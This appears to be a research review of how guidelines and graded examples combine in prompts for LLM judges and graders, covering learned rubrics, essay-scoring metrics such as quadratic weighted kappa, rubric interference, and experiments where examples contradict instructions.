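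Different constitutions can also fit the same choices about equally well. On PRISM, principles from DeepSeek v3.1 emphasized understanding the user's concerns and relationships, while principles from GPT-4o mini included inviting the user to say more and giving advice on cash flow. Judges with these constitutions scored 65.7% and 66.0%. A constitution that predicts people's choices may therefore be a poor explanation of those choices, and it could fail on new kinds of questions where the two sets of principles diverge.

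### Scoring rules learned from graded texts

*Learned-Rule-Augmented Large Language Model Evaluators* (Meng and Mao, 2025) applies the same idea to numerical grades. The method starts with an empty rubric. Each step adds a criterion or makes the wording of an existing one stricter or more lenient. A model then grades labelled texts on each criterion separately. The method averages these grades and rewards the rubric when the averages are close to the human scores.

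There are too many possible rubrics to try them all, so the method uses Monte Carlo tree search, which spends most of its effort on promising branches. At each point it follows the branch i with the highest value of

W_i / N_i + C × √(2 ln N_p / N_i)

W_i is the total reward from that branch so far, N_i is the number of visits to it, and N_p is the number of visits to its parent. The first term favors rubrics that have done well, the second favors rubrics the search has rarely tried, and C sets the balance between them.

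The table compares the learned rubrics with two other prompts, one that only asks for a score and one that asks the model to write its own criteria first. The essay figures are a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large errors more than small ones, and the summary figures are rank correlations with human scores.

| Model | Essays: score only | Own criteria | Learned rubric | Summaries: score only | Own criteria | Learned rubric |
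|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 0.086 | 0.055 | 0.298 | 0.009 | 0.493 | 0.586 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.163 | 0.546 | 0.569 | 0.600 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.286 | 0.122 | 0.316 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.456 |

The learned rubric did best in all six cases. On a simpler task, predicting the star rating of a product review, it gave the two Qwen models no clear advantage over writing their own criteria.

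But only the learned rubrics drew on human scores, from 200 texts per task, so they would be expected to do better. Comparing them with a prompt that showed the model a few of those graded texts would be more informative, but Meng and Mao did not do this, and they did not combine the rubrics with graded texts.

The essay rubric is fairly ordinary. For organization, a top score requires a logical structure and smooth transitions, which any model could have written without seeing any essays. The human scores mainly determined which criteria to keep and how strictly to apply them. That helped with the model's tendency to give mostly 2s and 3s when asked only for a score, although 4 was more common among the human scores. A few graded essays might have corrected this too, in which case the rubric and the examples would partly serve the same purpose.

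### What a stated reason adds

A method that uses only labels has to infer why people chose as they did. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response apologizes for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer and asks what the two words mean. The annotator chose the longer one because the shorter one seemed snarky and dismissive, but the label alone might suggest a preference for detail.

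Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, has a model turn such reasons into general principles. It then merges similar principles and keeps those that best predict the annotators' choices. When 51 people compared the resulting constitution with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, 41 preferred the new one for their own use.

This doesn't show that the reasons made the difference, because they produced only half of the new constitution. The other half came from a survey that asked people what principles AI should follow. Participants often explained their choice by citing safety, ethics or fairness, which came up far more often in the survey than in the annotators' reasons. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they were about equally willing to adopt principles from either constitution. Bell and colleagues didn't measure which constitution made a judge more accurate or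 test either one alongside the source comparisons.

Other experiments isolate the effect of giving reasons somewhat better. In PERSONAJUDGE, adding annotators' spoken explanations to their verdicts brought small gains. Databricks compared written feedback with labels alone for a judge that assessed how well answers interpreted technical terms. Feedback did slightly better with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. This makes sense if several labels together can rule out wrong explanations that fit a single label.

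Reasons may matter more on subjective questions. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on written feedback and compared them with judges trained only on whether their verdicts were right. The feedback-trained judges scored 2 to 9 points higher on subjective categories and about the same on objective ones. The training methods also differed, so the feedback may not explain the whole gain.

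### Adding the examples back

Some systems keep both the rule and the case it came from. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) describes one such judge. When an expert corrects one of its verdicts, a model writes a general rule and a corrected example, and the judge stores both.

*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (Hassell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether examples still help once a model has guidelines drawn from them. A model makes a prediction, then a critic that is given the right answer explains why the prediction was right or wrong and draws a general lesson. The guidelines summarize all these critiques, and the examples are the five past cases most similar to the new one, with their critiques.

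Four of the tasks involved personal taste. The model had to predict whether a game, book, anime or film belonged to a particular user's history, rather than choose between two responses. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Model | Neither | Guidelines | Examples | Both | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | GPT-4o mini | 52.8% | 60.1% | 62.7% | 62.4% | −7.6 |
| Books | GPT-4o mini | 52.0% | 45.5% | 53.8% | 54.2% | +6.9 |
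| Anime | GPT-4o mini | 47.9% | 48.8% | 54.4% | 61.7% | +6.4 |
| Films | GPT-4o mini | 49.9% | 58.7% | 57.7% | 59.3% | −7.2 |
| Games | o4-mini | 50.4% | 48.0% | 60.6% | 61.5% | +3.3 |
| Books | o4-mini | 49.3% | 48.2% | 50.5% | 52.4% | +3.0 |
| Anime | o4-mini | 51.1% | 48.9% | 68.1% | 68.3% | +2.4 |
| Films | o4-mini | 51.6% | 50.9% | 60.7% | 57.6% | −2.4 |

Adding the examples to the guidelines improved accuracy in all eight cases, by an average of 8.5 points, while adding the guidelines to the examples improved it by an average of only 1.1 points. The interaction estimates are noisy, with margins of error of roughly ±5 points or more if each prompt had a separate sample.

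Adding examples helped less when the guidelines already worked well alone. With GPT-4o mini, the guidelines alone raised accuracy by 7 points on games and 9 on films, and adding examples raised it by only another 2.3 and 0.6 points. In the other six cases, the guidelines alone had little effect on accuracy or lowered it, and adding examples raised it by 4 to 19 points. Some of this contrast would arise by chance, because a luckily high score for the guidelines alone makes the gain from adding examples look smaller, but the differences seem too large to be entirely due to chance. Examples can therefore become nearly redundant when guidelines capture what they show, but these guidelines usually didn't, much like the personas that Ryan and colleagues had a model write from users' choices.

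Results for the open-weight model Llama 4 Scout are harder to interpret. When o4-mini wrote the critiques, Llama 4 Scout did well on all four tasks with guidelines alone but scored close to chance with examples alone. When Llama 4 Scout or GPT-4o mini wrote the critiques, the pattern was reversed. The two rows of results may have been switched, so they are weak evidence either way.

The comparison also favors the examples. Each came with a critique that contained a general lesson, so the examples included some written guidance. On the taste tasks, similar cases with critiques outperformed similar cases with only labels by an average of 2.9 points for GPT-4o mini and 1.8 for o4-mini. But the critiques were guesses at the user's reasons, and critiques from a weak model can lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 4.1 points when it used critiques it had written itself.

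It is also easier to retrieve a similar film than a similar dispute about two chatbot responses. A direct test for a preference judge would be to give it an extracted constitution, add a few of the comparisons the constitution was extracted from, and measure how much the added examples help on new comparisons. This would be cheap to run, since Clifford and colleagues estimate that all the results in their paper cost about $250 in model calls.

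## Studies of models grading single answers

In these studies, the model sees one answer at a time and either scores it or decides which criteria on a list it meets. Teachers who want a model to grade written work usually have a rubric and graded answers, and often put both in the prompt. Researchers have therefore combined guidelines and examples more often in this setting than in preference judging.

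### A rubric and graded examples in one course

*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (Poličar, Curk and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in a bioinformatics course with 119 students. Teaching assistants graded 670 answers to 36 questions by hand. Each question had one to four criteria, and the models judged which ones an answer met. The full prompt contained a correct answer, the rubric and up to ten graded examples. With this prompt, five of the models matched the assistants on 85% to 90% of decisions. The smallest, Llama 8B, matched them on 75%.

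The researchers then tried leaving out the examples or the rubric. With the rubric alone, the models were too strict and missed criteria that the assistants thought an answer had met. With the examples alone, they were too generous. With both, their grades fell in between and came closest to the assistants' grades on average.

But the full prompt did not clearly reduce the number of mistakes. All three prompts had similar accuracy, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. Grades can be right on average despite these mistakes, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, a grader that wrongly denies 12% of criteria and wrongly grants 2% has the same 86% accuracy as one that makes 7% of each mistake, but only the second grader's grades are right on average. This matters to students because their marks add up over many questions.

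Examples alone did much worse on hard and open-ended questions. Poličar and colleagues suggest that answers to simple questions resemble each other, so a few examples cover most of them, while answers to harder questions vary too much for this to work. They conclude that hard questions need a rubric. However, only four of the 36 questions were hard, and only two were open-ended. They had also revised the rubric after comparing GPT-4o's grades with the assistants' grades on these same answers, which gives any prompt with the rubric an advantage.

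They did not test a prompt with neither examples nor guidelines, so the interaction I is unknown. Even that prompt would presumably have included the correct answer, which gives a judge some of the same guidance as a rubric.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Essay graders give scores on a scale, and a score that is off by one is a smaller mistake than a score that is off by three. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) takes this into account. It is the most widely used measure in essay scoring, according to *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), and it is a version of the Cohen's kappa described earlier:

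QWK = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average squared difference between the model's score and the human score for the same essay. D_chance is the average squared difference after shuffling the scores, so that each model score meets a random human score. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. An equivalent formula separates two ways of losing points:

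QWK = 2 r s_m s_h / (s_m² + s_h² + b²)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, s_m and s_h are the standard deviations of the model's and the human's scores, and b is the difference between their averages. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of one point, and a model gives every essay exactly one point more than the human does. Then r is 1, b is 1, and QWK is 2/3. If the averages match and r is still 1, but the model's scores have half the spread of the human scores, QWK is 0.8. A prompt can therefore raise QWK a good deal by correcting the average and spread of a model's scores, without improving how it ranks the essays.

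### Removing the examples or the detail

In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring*, Huynh, Guerin and Callwood (2026) developed a method for grading interviews in which applicants to healthcare courses respond to short scenarios, such as a friend's grief. They also applied it to essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a public competition. Llama 4 Maverick graded each trait of an essay, such as ideas or word choice, in a separate prompt with three examples, one scored low, one medium and one high.

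The researchers then tested two reduced prompts. One had no examples. The other kept the examples but replaced the detailed rubric with a generic one, in which a top score means, for instance, "a clear and consistent command of this trait". The table gives QWK averaged over traits:

| Essay topic | Detailed rubric and examples | Detailed rubric only | Generic rubric and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
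| Patience | 0.638 | 0.508 | 0.561 |
| Laughter | 0.663 | 0.503 | 0.543 |

Removing the examples lowered agreement on all ten traits, and making the rubric generic lowered it on nine. Each aid therefore contributed something the other did not. This result is much clearer than any from the crossed experiments on preference judges.

The fourth prompt, a generic rubric with no examples, is again missing. If it had a QWK of 0.43 on the patience essays and 0.38 on the laughter essays, the effects of the detailed rubric and the examples would add exactly. A lower score would mean that the effects overlap, and a higher one would mean that the detailed rubric and the examples together raise QWK by more than the sum of their separate gains.

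#### Which examples set the scale

Huynh, Guerin and Callwood also varied the examples for one interview question. Their model, Llama 3.1 405B, tended to score responses too high. Its average QWK over nine criteria was 0.215 without examples, 0.280 with three high-scoring examples, 0.329 with three low-scoring ones, and 0.363 with one low, one medium and one high. Adding a fourth example lowered agreement, and the model's scores drifted toward the score of whichever example came last.

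Showing the three past responses most similar to the new one gave a QWK of only 0.292. People had scored most responses between 4 and 6 out of 7, so few of the similar responses had low scores. For setting a scale, a range of scores seems to matter more than similarity, although methods that retrieved similar cases did well in content moderation. The best set's lead is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked it after trying about two dozen sets.

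*Specialists or Generalists?* (2026) also credits examples with helping a model calibrate its essay scores. Two examples for each score level, twelve in all, raised QWK from 0.566 to 0.717. The share of essays given exactly the human score rose only from 49% to 54%, so much of the gain must have come from smaller errors on the rest.

### Adding examples to a rubric

Two other experiments added examples to a prompt that already had a rubric. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model made 819 decisions about whether chemistry answers met certain criteria. Adding five examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 wrong decisions but making 32 correct ones wrong. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in fifty if the decisions were independent, but several decisions concern the same answer, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

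*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on ASAP essays. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of the scores instead of their values, so scoring every essay one point too high does not lower τ. Without ties, τ is the share of essay pairs that the model puts in the same order as people do, minus the share it puts in the opposite order.

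When each of 13 criteria had its own prompt, adding three examples and some extra context raised GPT-4o's τ on every criterion, by 0.05 on average. Llama's τ changed by about zero on average, rising significantly on two criteria and falling significantly on three. The researchers conclude that representative examples help, but their results support this only for GPT-4o. They also didn't test the examples separately from the extra context.

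They also gave the models examples for a different task, rating how well a response follows instructions. Three examples raised τ from 0.54 to 0.59 for GPT-4o and from 0.47 to 0.58 for Llama, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### When a detailed rubric helps

*Concept-based Rubrics Improve LLM Formative Assessment and Data Synthesis* (Wei, Beckman and colleagues, 2025) directly compared rubrics with examples. GPT-4o mini marked short answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its prompt contained a correct answer, plus either a rubric for that question or up to five examples for each label.

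The rubric did better than the examples on two sets of statistics questions, by about 10% on ISTUDIO and 8% on CLASSIFIES, but tied for the worst result on ASAP's short-answer questions. This may be because the ASAP rubrics are less specific. For an ISTUDIO question on how to decide whether a student has a good ear for music, an answer gets full marks if it names or paraphrases a suitable statistical procedure, such as a binomial one. For an ASAP question on how an author organized an article, an answer gets full marks if it "fulfills all the requirements of the task", which leaves the model to work out what those requirements are.

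To measure this difference, Wei and colleagues scored how similar each rubric was in meaning to the correct answer. The scores averaged 0.61 for CLASSIFIES, 0.52 for ISTUDIO and 0.23 for ASAP. These averages fit their explanation, but three datasets are too few to confirm it. The ASAP grades may also be harder to predict by any method, since smaller models trained on graded answers reached only about 73% accuracy on ASAP, compared with 83% to 87% on the other two datasets. The researchers did not test the rubric and examples together.

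A longer rubric can even make grading worse. In *Learning to Grade Efficiently*, Manakina and Bogdanov (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade essays from IELTS, an English test for people who want to study or work abroad. Examples reduced the average error from about 1.5 points on the nine-point scale to between 0.85 and 1.0. But adding detailed descriptions of the official criteria to the best prompt, which already had examples, lowered QWK from 0.566 to 0.485.

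These descriptions list things to consider, such as how relevant the candidate's ideas are, without saying what earns a 5 or a 7. The model had probably learned about IELTS in training, so it may have gained little from the list. The size of the loss is uncertain, because a QWK difference of 0.08 could be chance if the figures come only from the essays sent to each version of this prompt. There were about 330 to 350 per version, assigned by a program that sent more essays to whichever prompt was doing best. The researchers report that removing the descriptions helped with every type of prompt, including those without examples. They give exact figures only for the one with examples, so this comparison does not provide a value for I either.

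Huynh, Shelby and colleagues also conclude that complex rubrics reduce agreement with people. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing three essay questions, which differed in topic and type as well as in rubric complexity. A better test would be to rewrite one rubric at several levels of complexity and grade the same essays with each version.

### Examples inside a criterion

A rubric can also include examples within its criteria. In *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 2,593 criteria for judging long research reports written by AI systems. Some versions of the criteria had short illustrations in brackets, such as the name of a policy or study that a good report might mention. These illustrations make the guideline itself more specific by showing what would satisfy a criterion, but they are not past cases with verdicts.

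Sharma and colleagues measured agreement with human graders by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Adding illustrative examples raised agreement by 1.2 to 2.8 points when the model could only answer yes or no, and by 2.5 to 3.6 points when it could also give partial credit. When a language model rewrote the criteria with further qualifications and examples, agreement fell by 15 to 22 points. The researchers think the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria.

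Another risk is that a grader may treat illustrations as a list of requirements. One grading prompt for HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, addresses this by instructing the model that when a criterion contains a phrase like "such as", a response can meet it without mentioning every example.

Having a model rewrite a rubric does not always do such damage. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite rubrics and told it not to add new ideas. They tested the rewritten rubrics with five judges on three datasets, and the judges' agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on each dataset.

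In their main experiment, they found the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had the model clarify only those. Where possible, they attached pairs of examples, one that all five judges had passed and one that all five had failed. On a set of news summaries, this raised a common measure of agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646. The judges' agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

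The likely reason is that all the new information came from models. The verdicts on the attached examples were the judges' own, so they could settle how to read an ambiguous sentence but couldn't show how people had read it. When Han and Kim made the same kind of edit to randomly chosen parts of the rubric as a control, agreement with people was slightly better on all three datasets, though the differences could be chance. Human verdicts on even a few of the disputed cases might have improved agreement more than the clearer wording did.

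### Criteria that affect each other

A grader can check all the criteria in one prompt or use a separate prompt for each. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this choice changes the verdicts. "Rubric interference" here means that the verdict on one criterion depends on which others are in the prompt. It differs from the interference between guidelines and examples in a 2×2 comparison.

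Qwen3 32B checked HealthBench responses against up to ten criteria each. Its verdicts on individual criteria matched across the two set-ups 89% of the time, but all the verdicts matched for only 36% of responses. Random variation cannot explain these differences, because repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. On scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between the two set-ups grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Changing the order of the criteria or adding irrelevant ones also altered the verdicts.

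The researchers compared four models' HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1. Two models agreed with GPT-4.1 more when they checked the criteria separately, and two when they checked them together, so the verdicts that differed between the two methods were not necessarily worse.

Comparisons with human scores favor separate prompts more clearly, at least for some tasks. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama answer a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a response followed instructions. With all the questions in one prompt, both models answered yes too readily, and Kendall's τ was about 0.17 for each. With separate prompts, it was 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for Llama. On essays, separate prompts were significantly better for 11 of 13 criteria with Llama, but with GPT-4o they were better for six and worse for four.

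Separate prompts also let each criterion have its own examples. An interview response might show strong empathy but poor judgment, so it could serve as an example of a high score on one criterion and a low score on the other. Huynh, Guerin and Callwood chose examples this way for their final method, and QWK on the interview question rose from 0.363 to 0.533. They also had a model clean up the transcripts first, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from separating the criteria and how much from better-matched examples.

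A preference judge with several guidelines usually gets them all in one prompt and has to weigh them against each other. If its interpretation of one guideline depends on the others, examples might reduce that dependence by showing how the guidelines work together, or they might increase it, but none of these experiments measured which.

### What carries over to preference judges

Examples helped much more in several of these studies than in preference judging, where their effects were often small and sometimes negative. This may be partly because a grader has to learn a scale. Suppose a model chooses between two responses by giving each a hidden score. If it scores both one point too high, it still picks the better one. Examples that correct this error could raise QWK from 0.67 to 1, as in the calculation above, without changing any preference verdicts. Similarly, a judge that is too strict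 or too lenient gets verdicts on yes-or-no criteria wrong but can still pick the better of two responses.

Kendall's τ is a better guide to what might carry over, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ) / 2. GPT-4o's average gain of 0.05 would therefore mean about 2.5 percentage points more accuracy on pairs of essays, and Llama's gain would mean almost no change. These estimates are consistent with the small effects in the experiments on preference judges. They are rough, because many essays have tied human scores and a model may compare two essays differently when it sees them side by side.

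Preference judges that can call a tie do have a scale to learn, because they must determine how large a difference makes one response win. Examples of ties could in principle show where people set that threshold. In PERSONAJUDGE, however, judges given neutral examples still chose "neutral" far too rarely on harmlessness.

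## Experiments in which examples contradict instructions

Most of the prompts so far contained guidelines and examples that were meant to agree. They can easily conflict in practice, for instance when a developer rewrites a guideline and keeps the old examples. Here is an invented prompt with room for one example:

> Which response to the question is better? Prefer the more concise response, as long as it is correct and complete. Answer A or B.
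>
> *(an example, with its verdict)*
>
> *(a new question and its two responses)*

The longer response wins in each of these three examples, but for different reasons:

| Question | Response A | Response B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | Seven minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one. | Eggs are a popular breakfast all over the world. Boil yours for seven minutes for a soft yolk or ten for a firm one. | B |
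| At what temperature does water boil at sea level? | 90°C. | Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at lower temperatures in the mountains. | B |
| Can I thaw chicken on the counter? | No. | No. The outside gets warm enough for bacteria to grow while the middle is still frozen. Thaw it in the fridge. | B |

The egg verdict contradicts the guideline, because the longer response adds only small talk. The water verdict follows the guideline, because the short response is wrong. But if the longer response happened to win in every example in a prompt, the judge might learn to prefer length. The chicken verdict clarifies the guideline by showing that a bare "No" doesn't count as complete.

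Suppose the new question has two correct and complete responses, and one of them is padded. With the water or chicken example in the prompt, the shorter response should still win. With the egg example, the padded response may well match the human label if the same person labelled both pairs, and a judge that follows the guideline then loses accuracy. If the egg label was a mistake, following the guideline is better. Most experiments on such conflicts measure whether the model follows the instruction, not whether its verdict is accurate.

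### An instruction against up to 50 scripted answers

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested how many contrary examples it takes to override an instruction. At the start of a conversation, the user tells the model how to answer every question, for example always with "USA". The researchers then insert 1 to 50 scripted answers that break the instruction, for example by always saying "EU", and present them as the model's own. The model answers the next question freely, and the researchers record whether it follows the instruction or the pattern.

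They ran 13 models at 12 different conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions at each length. Five of the instructions asked for a fixed output, such as "USA" or "The earth is round". Another eight asked for a fuller task, such as translating each question into Russian while the scripted answers were in French. Averaged over all lengths, the models followed the instruction 27% of the time for fixed outputs and 43% of the time for fuller tasks. The models varied widely:

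| Model | Fixed output | Fuller tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |

Scores on a test of hard science questions, a measure of general ability, did not significantly predict how often a model followed the instruction on either kind of task. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable judge will follow its guidelines when the examples contradict them.

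These averages weight long conversations heavily, while a judge's prompt often has only a few examples. On fuller tasks, nine of the 13 models still followed the instruction more than half of the time after four scripted answers. On fixed outputs, most models had fallen below half by the third scripted answer.

#### One-word answers

In fuller tasks, unlike those with fixed outputs, the model has to use the question and its answers vary. Camassa and Shiller examined these two differences separately in two further tests on three models. In one, the model had to classify each question as "science" or "humanities" and answer with that word alone, while the scripted answers always said "economics". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write a few sentences about a random animal, while the scripted answers were about geography, or the reverse.

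| Task | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| One-word classification | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Sentences on a random topic | 40–42% | 79–94% | 51–73% |
| Fuller tasks | 38% | 57% | 70% |

One-word classification gave results close to those for fixed outputs, even though the model had to understand each question. For Gemma and GPT-5.2, varied answers helped much more. The classification result matters because many preference judges also read a complicated input and answer with a single letter.

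But the scripted answers repeated one word, so a model could follow the pattern by copying. A judge's examples usually include both A and B verdicts. If the longer response always wins but is sometimes A and sometimes B, the judge has to compare lengths to continue the pattern. The classification result therefore applies most directly to examples that all have the same verdict.

The scripted answers also look like the model's own past behaviour, which its later answers may stay consistent with, whereas the labelled comparisons given to a judge are usually someone else's verdicts, presented as a standard to copy. This difference could make a judge more or less likely to follow its examples, and the experiment can't show which.

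#### Reasoning and warnings

Both models tested with and without reasoning did better when they reasoned before answering. Hermes-4 70B rose from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on fuller tasks. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 reached 64% on fixed outputs and 92% on fuller tasks.

The size of GPT-5.2's gain on fixed outputs is slightly uncertain because Camassa and Shiller give its score without reasoning as 10% in their main results but 17% in the comparison with reasoning. They don't explain the difference. The 17% and the number of scripted answers at which GPT-5.2 fell to half both match its results on one-word classification, so Camassa and Shiller may have copied the wrong condition into the comparison. The gain is about 50 points with either figure.

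The written reasoning shows that models can fail in different ways. In one trial, Hermes wrote that it should answer "USA" and then answered "EU". In another, after 43 scripted translations into French, it wrote that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake. The second conclusion is reasonable, because if a developer's examples consistently contradict a guideline, the guideline may well be the mistake.

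A developer could try to prevent this by stating in the prompt whether the instructions or the examples take priority. In a small test of a similar idea, Camassa and Shiller warned six models that the earlier answers were scripted and that the instruction would still apply afterwards. Five models then followed the instruction more often, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attribute this drop to noise from a small sample, but it seems far too large for that. A warning could therefore make some models follow instructions less often, so it would be worth testing on the actual judge.

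### What the model already favours

In the same experiments, models followed an instruction more often when it agreed with their training. They followed an instruction to keep answering "I love being helpful" 32% of the time, compared with 18% for "I hate being helpful". The rates were 33% for "The earth is round" and 23% for "The earth is flat".

Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for much of this. It followed 87% of the instructions that agreed with its training and 6% of those that didn't. Because the scripted answers always contradicted the instruction, it mostly gave the true or friendly answer, whether that answer matched the instruction or the pattern. Several other models showed almost no difference. On fuller tasks the effect was smaller and less consistent. Kimi K2, for example, followed instructions to express a dislike of being helpful 51 percentage points more often than instructions to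 express a liking for it.

A judge's training thus influences its verdicts, along with the guidelines and the examples. If a guideline requires something the judge already tends to reward, such as correct answers, contrary examples may have little effect. They could have more effect on how the judge applies an unusual house rule, which is the kind of rule a developer most needs to write down.

A judge can also disregard a rule when no examples oppose it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen2.5 7B check medical answers from HealthBench against individual criteria. They used another small model to rewrite each criterion so that it meant the opposite. Applying the new criterion should have reversed the verdict, but Qwen reversed it in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by Llama.

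One explanation is that the judge relies more on its own standard for a good medical answer than on the criterion. But the judge may simply have been weak, as it often missed changes in the answer as well as in the criterion. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion fixed and compared an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in only 37.7% of cases.

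Some of the reversed criteria may also have been flawed, although the researchers checked them by hand. An answer that doesn't mention doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor", so a judge that fails it on both is correct. The experiment shows that this judge was unreliable, but not how much of the unreliability came from its training.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) uses a design that helps separate these explanations. It gives small models instructions that conflict with the usual goal of a familiar task, and distinguishes failures to follow the instruction from a lack of knowledge about the task. A similar test for a judge would first check that the judge can identify answers that mention a doctor, then ask it to reward the answers that don't.

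### One rule and one contrary use

One contrary example may be enough to undo a rule. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) gave Qwen2.5 14B a rule that changes a word's meaning, for example that "letter" means "mouse". The model then had to complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". The researchers used 30 words, which make 870 ordered pairs.

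Without a rule, the model gave the normal word ("mouse") an average probability of 18% and the other word ("letter") about 0%. With the rule, the normal word fell to 2% and the other rose to 59%, so the model had applied the rule.

The researchers then added one more sentence between the rule and the test. An ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more likely completion again. The same sentence weakened the opposite rule, that "mouse" means "letter", but did not reverse its effect. A sentence that used the words as the rule required, such as "The letter eats crumbs", changed almost nothing.

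This experiment is a full 2×2 comparison of the rule and the sentence. The sentence had almost no effect alone but sometimes cancelled the rule completely, which is a large interaction. Testing the sentence only by itself would have suggested that it was harmless. Similarly, an example that barely affects a judge's accuracy by itself could still weaken a guideline.

The comparison with a judge has limits, however. The rule required the model to set aside the normal meaning of a common word, so the model's training favored an ordinary sentence. Most guidelines require something less unusual. The results also come from one model, and the pairs are not independent because the same 30 words recur in all of them.

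### Accidental patterns

The water example is a problem only if the judge learns "longer wins" from it instead of "correct wins". *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of ambiguity in two versions of GPT-3. The researchers gave each model 16 examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. For instance, every review labeled 1 was a positive film review, and every review labeled 0 was a negative restaurant review. They then tested the model on cases where the two features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

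With reviews, both models strongly preferred to go by sentiment. Such a preference protects a model from accidental patterns when it matches what the developer wants. On other tasks the preference was weaker, and the researchers tried four ways to steer the models toward the intended feature. These included adding an instruction that named the feature and replacing half of the examples with ones that broke the accidental pattern. These are the shares of test cases in which the model went by the intended feature:

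| Model | Ambiguous examples | With instruction | With half the examples replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, original | 39.5% | 41.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-3, trained to follow instructions | 59.1% | 71.3% | 68.5% |

For the model trained to follow instructions, the instruction worked about as well as better examples. This suggests that a guideline can help a judge ignore an accidental pattern, although more than a quarter of the answers still followed the wrong feature. Si and colleagues did not test the instruction and the better examples together, so the two gains might add up or overlap.

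Length was especially hard to control. In one task, the model decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the accidental feature was whether the second sentence was shorter or longer than the first. When told to go by length, the instruction-trained model did so in only 34% of the cases where length and meaning disagreed. Replacing half of the examples raised this to 40%. Adding a fixed explanation to every example, stating that length was the reason for its label, raised it to 54%.

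Following a guideline about conciseness also requires a model to compare the lengths of two texts, so this result is discouraging. But these models are very old, and they had to attach meaningless labels to a feature unrelated to the task. "Prefer the more concise response" is a more natural instruction, and a current judge may follow it easily.

These results also give a rough idea of what clarifying examples can do, because replacing half of the examples resolved an ambiguity that the rest had left. The chicken example is somewhat different, since it would clarify the meaning of a word in the guideline. Han and Kim's attached pairs of examples, described above, are closer to the chicken example, but they did not detectably improve agreement with people.

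### How much the labels matter

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models 16 examples each and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and two ways of computing the answer, this usually lowered performance by no more than 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. For a time, these results made it seem possible that contradictory labels hardly mattered.

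Making every label wrong sometimes hurt performance more. GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples. Other changes to the examples often had a larger effect. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences, or the labels with random English words, could lower performance by up to 16 points. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mostly show a model what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to format an answer.

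On this account, examples help a model recognize a task that it already knows. Bad labels in a judge's prompt would then be fairly harmless, but good ones would teach the judge little about what people prefer. This is compatible with the results for PaLM 2 on summaries and helpfulness, where hand-picked examples mostly made no difference or did slight harm.

But random labels are a weak form of contradiction. With two possible labels, about half of the random ones are correct, and the rest don't support any other rule. A consistent pattern can have a much larger effect. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", and then tested them on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

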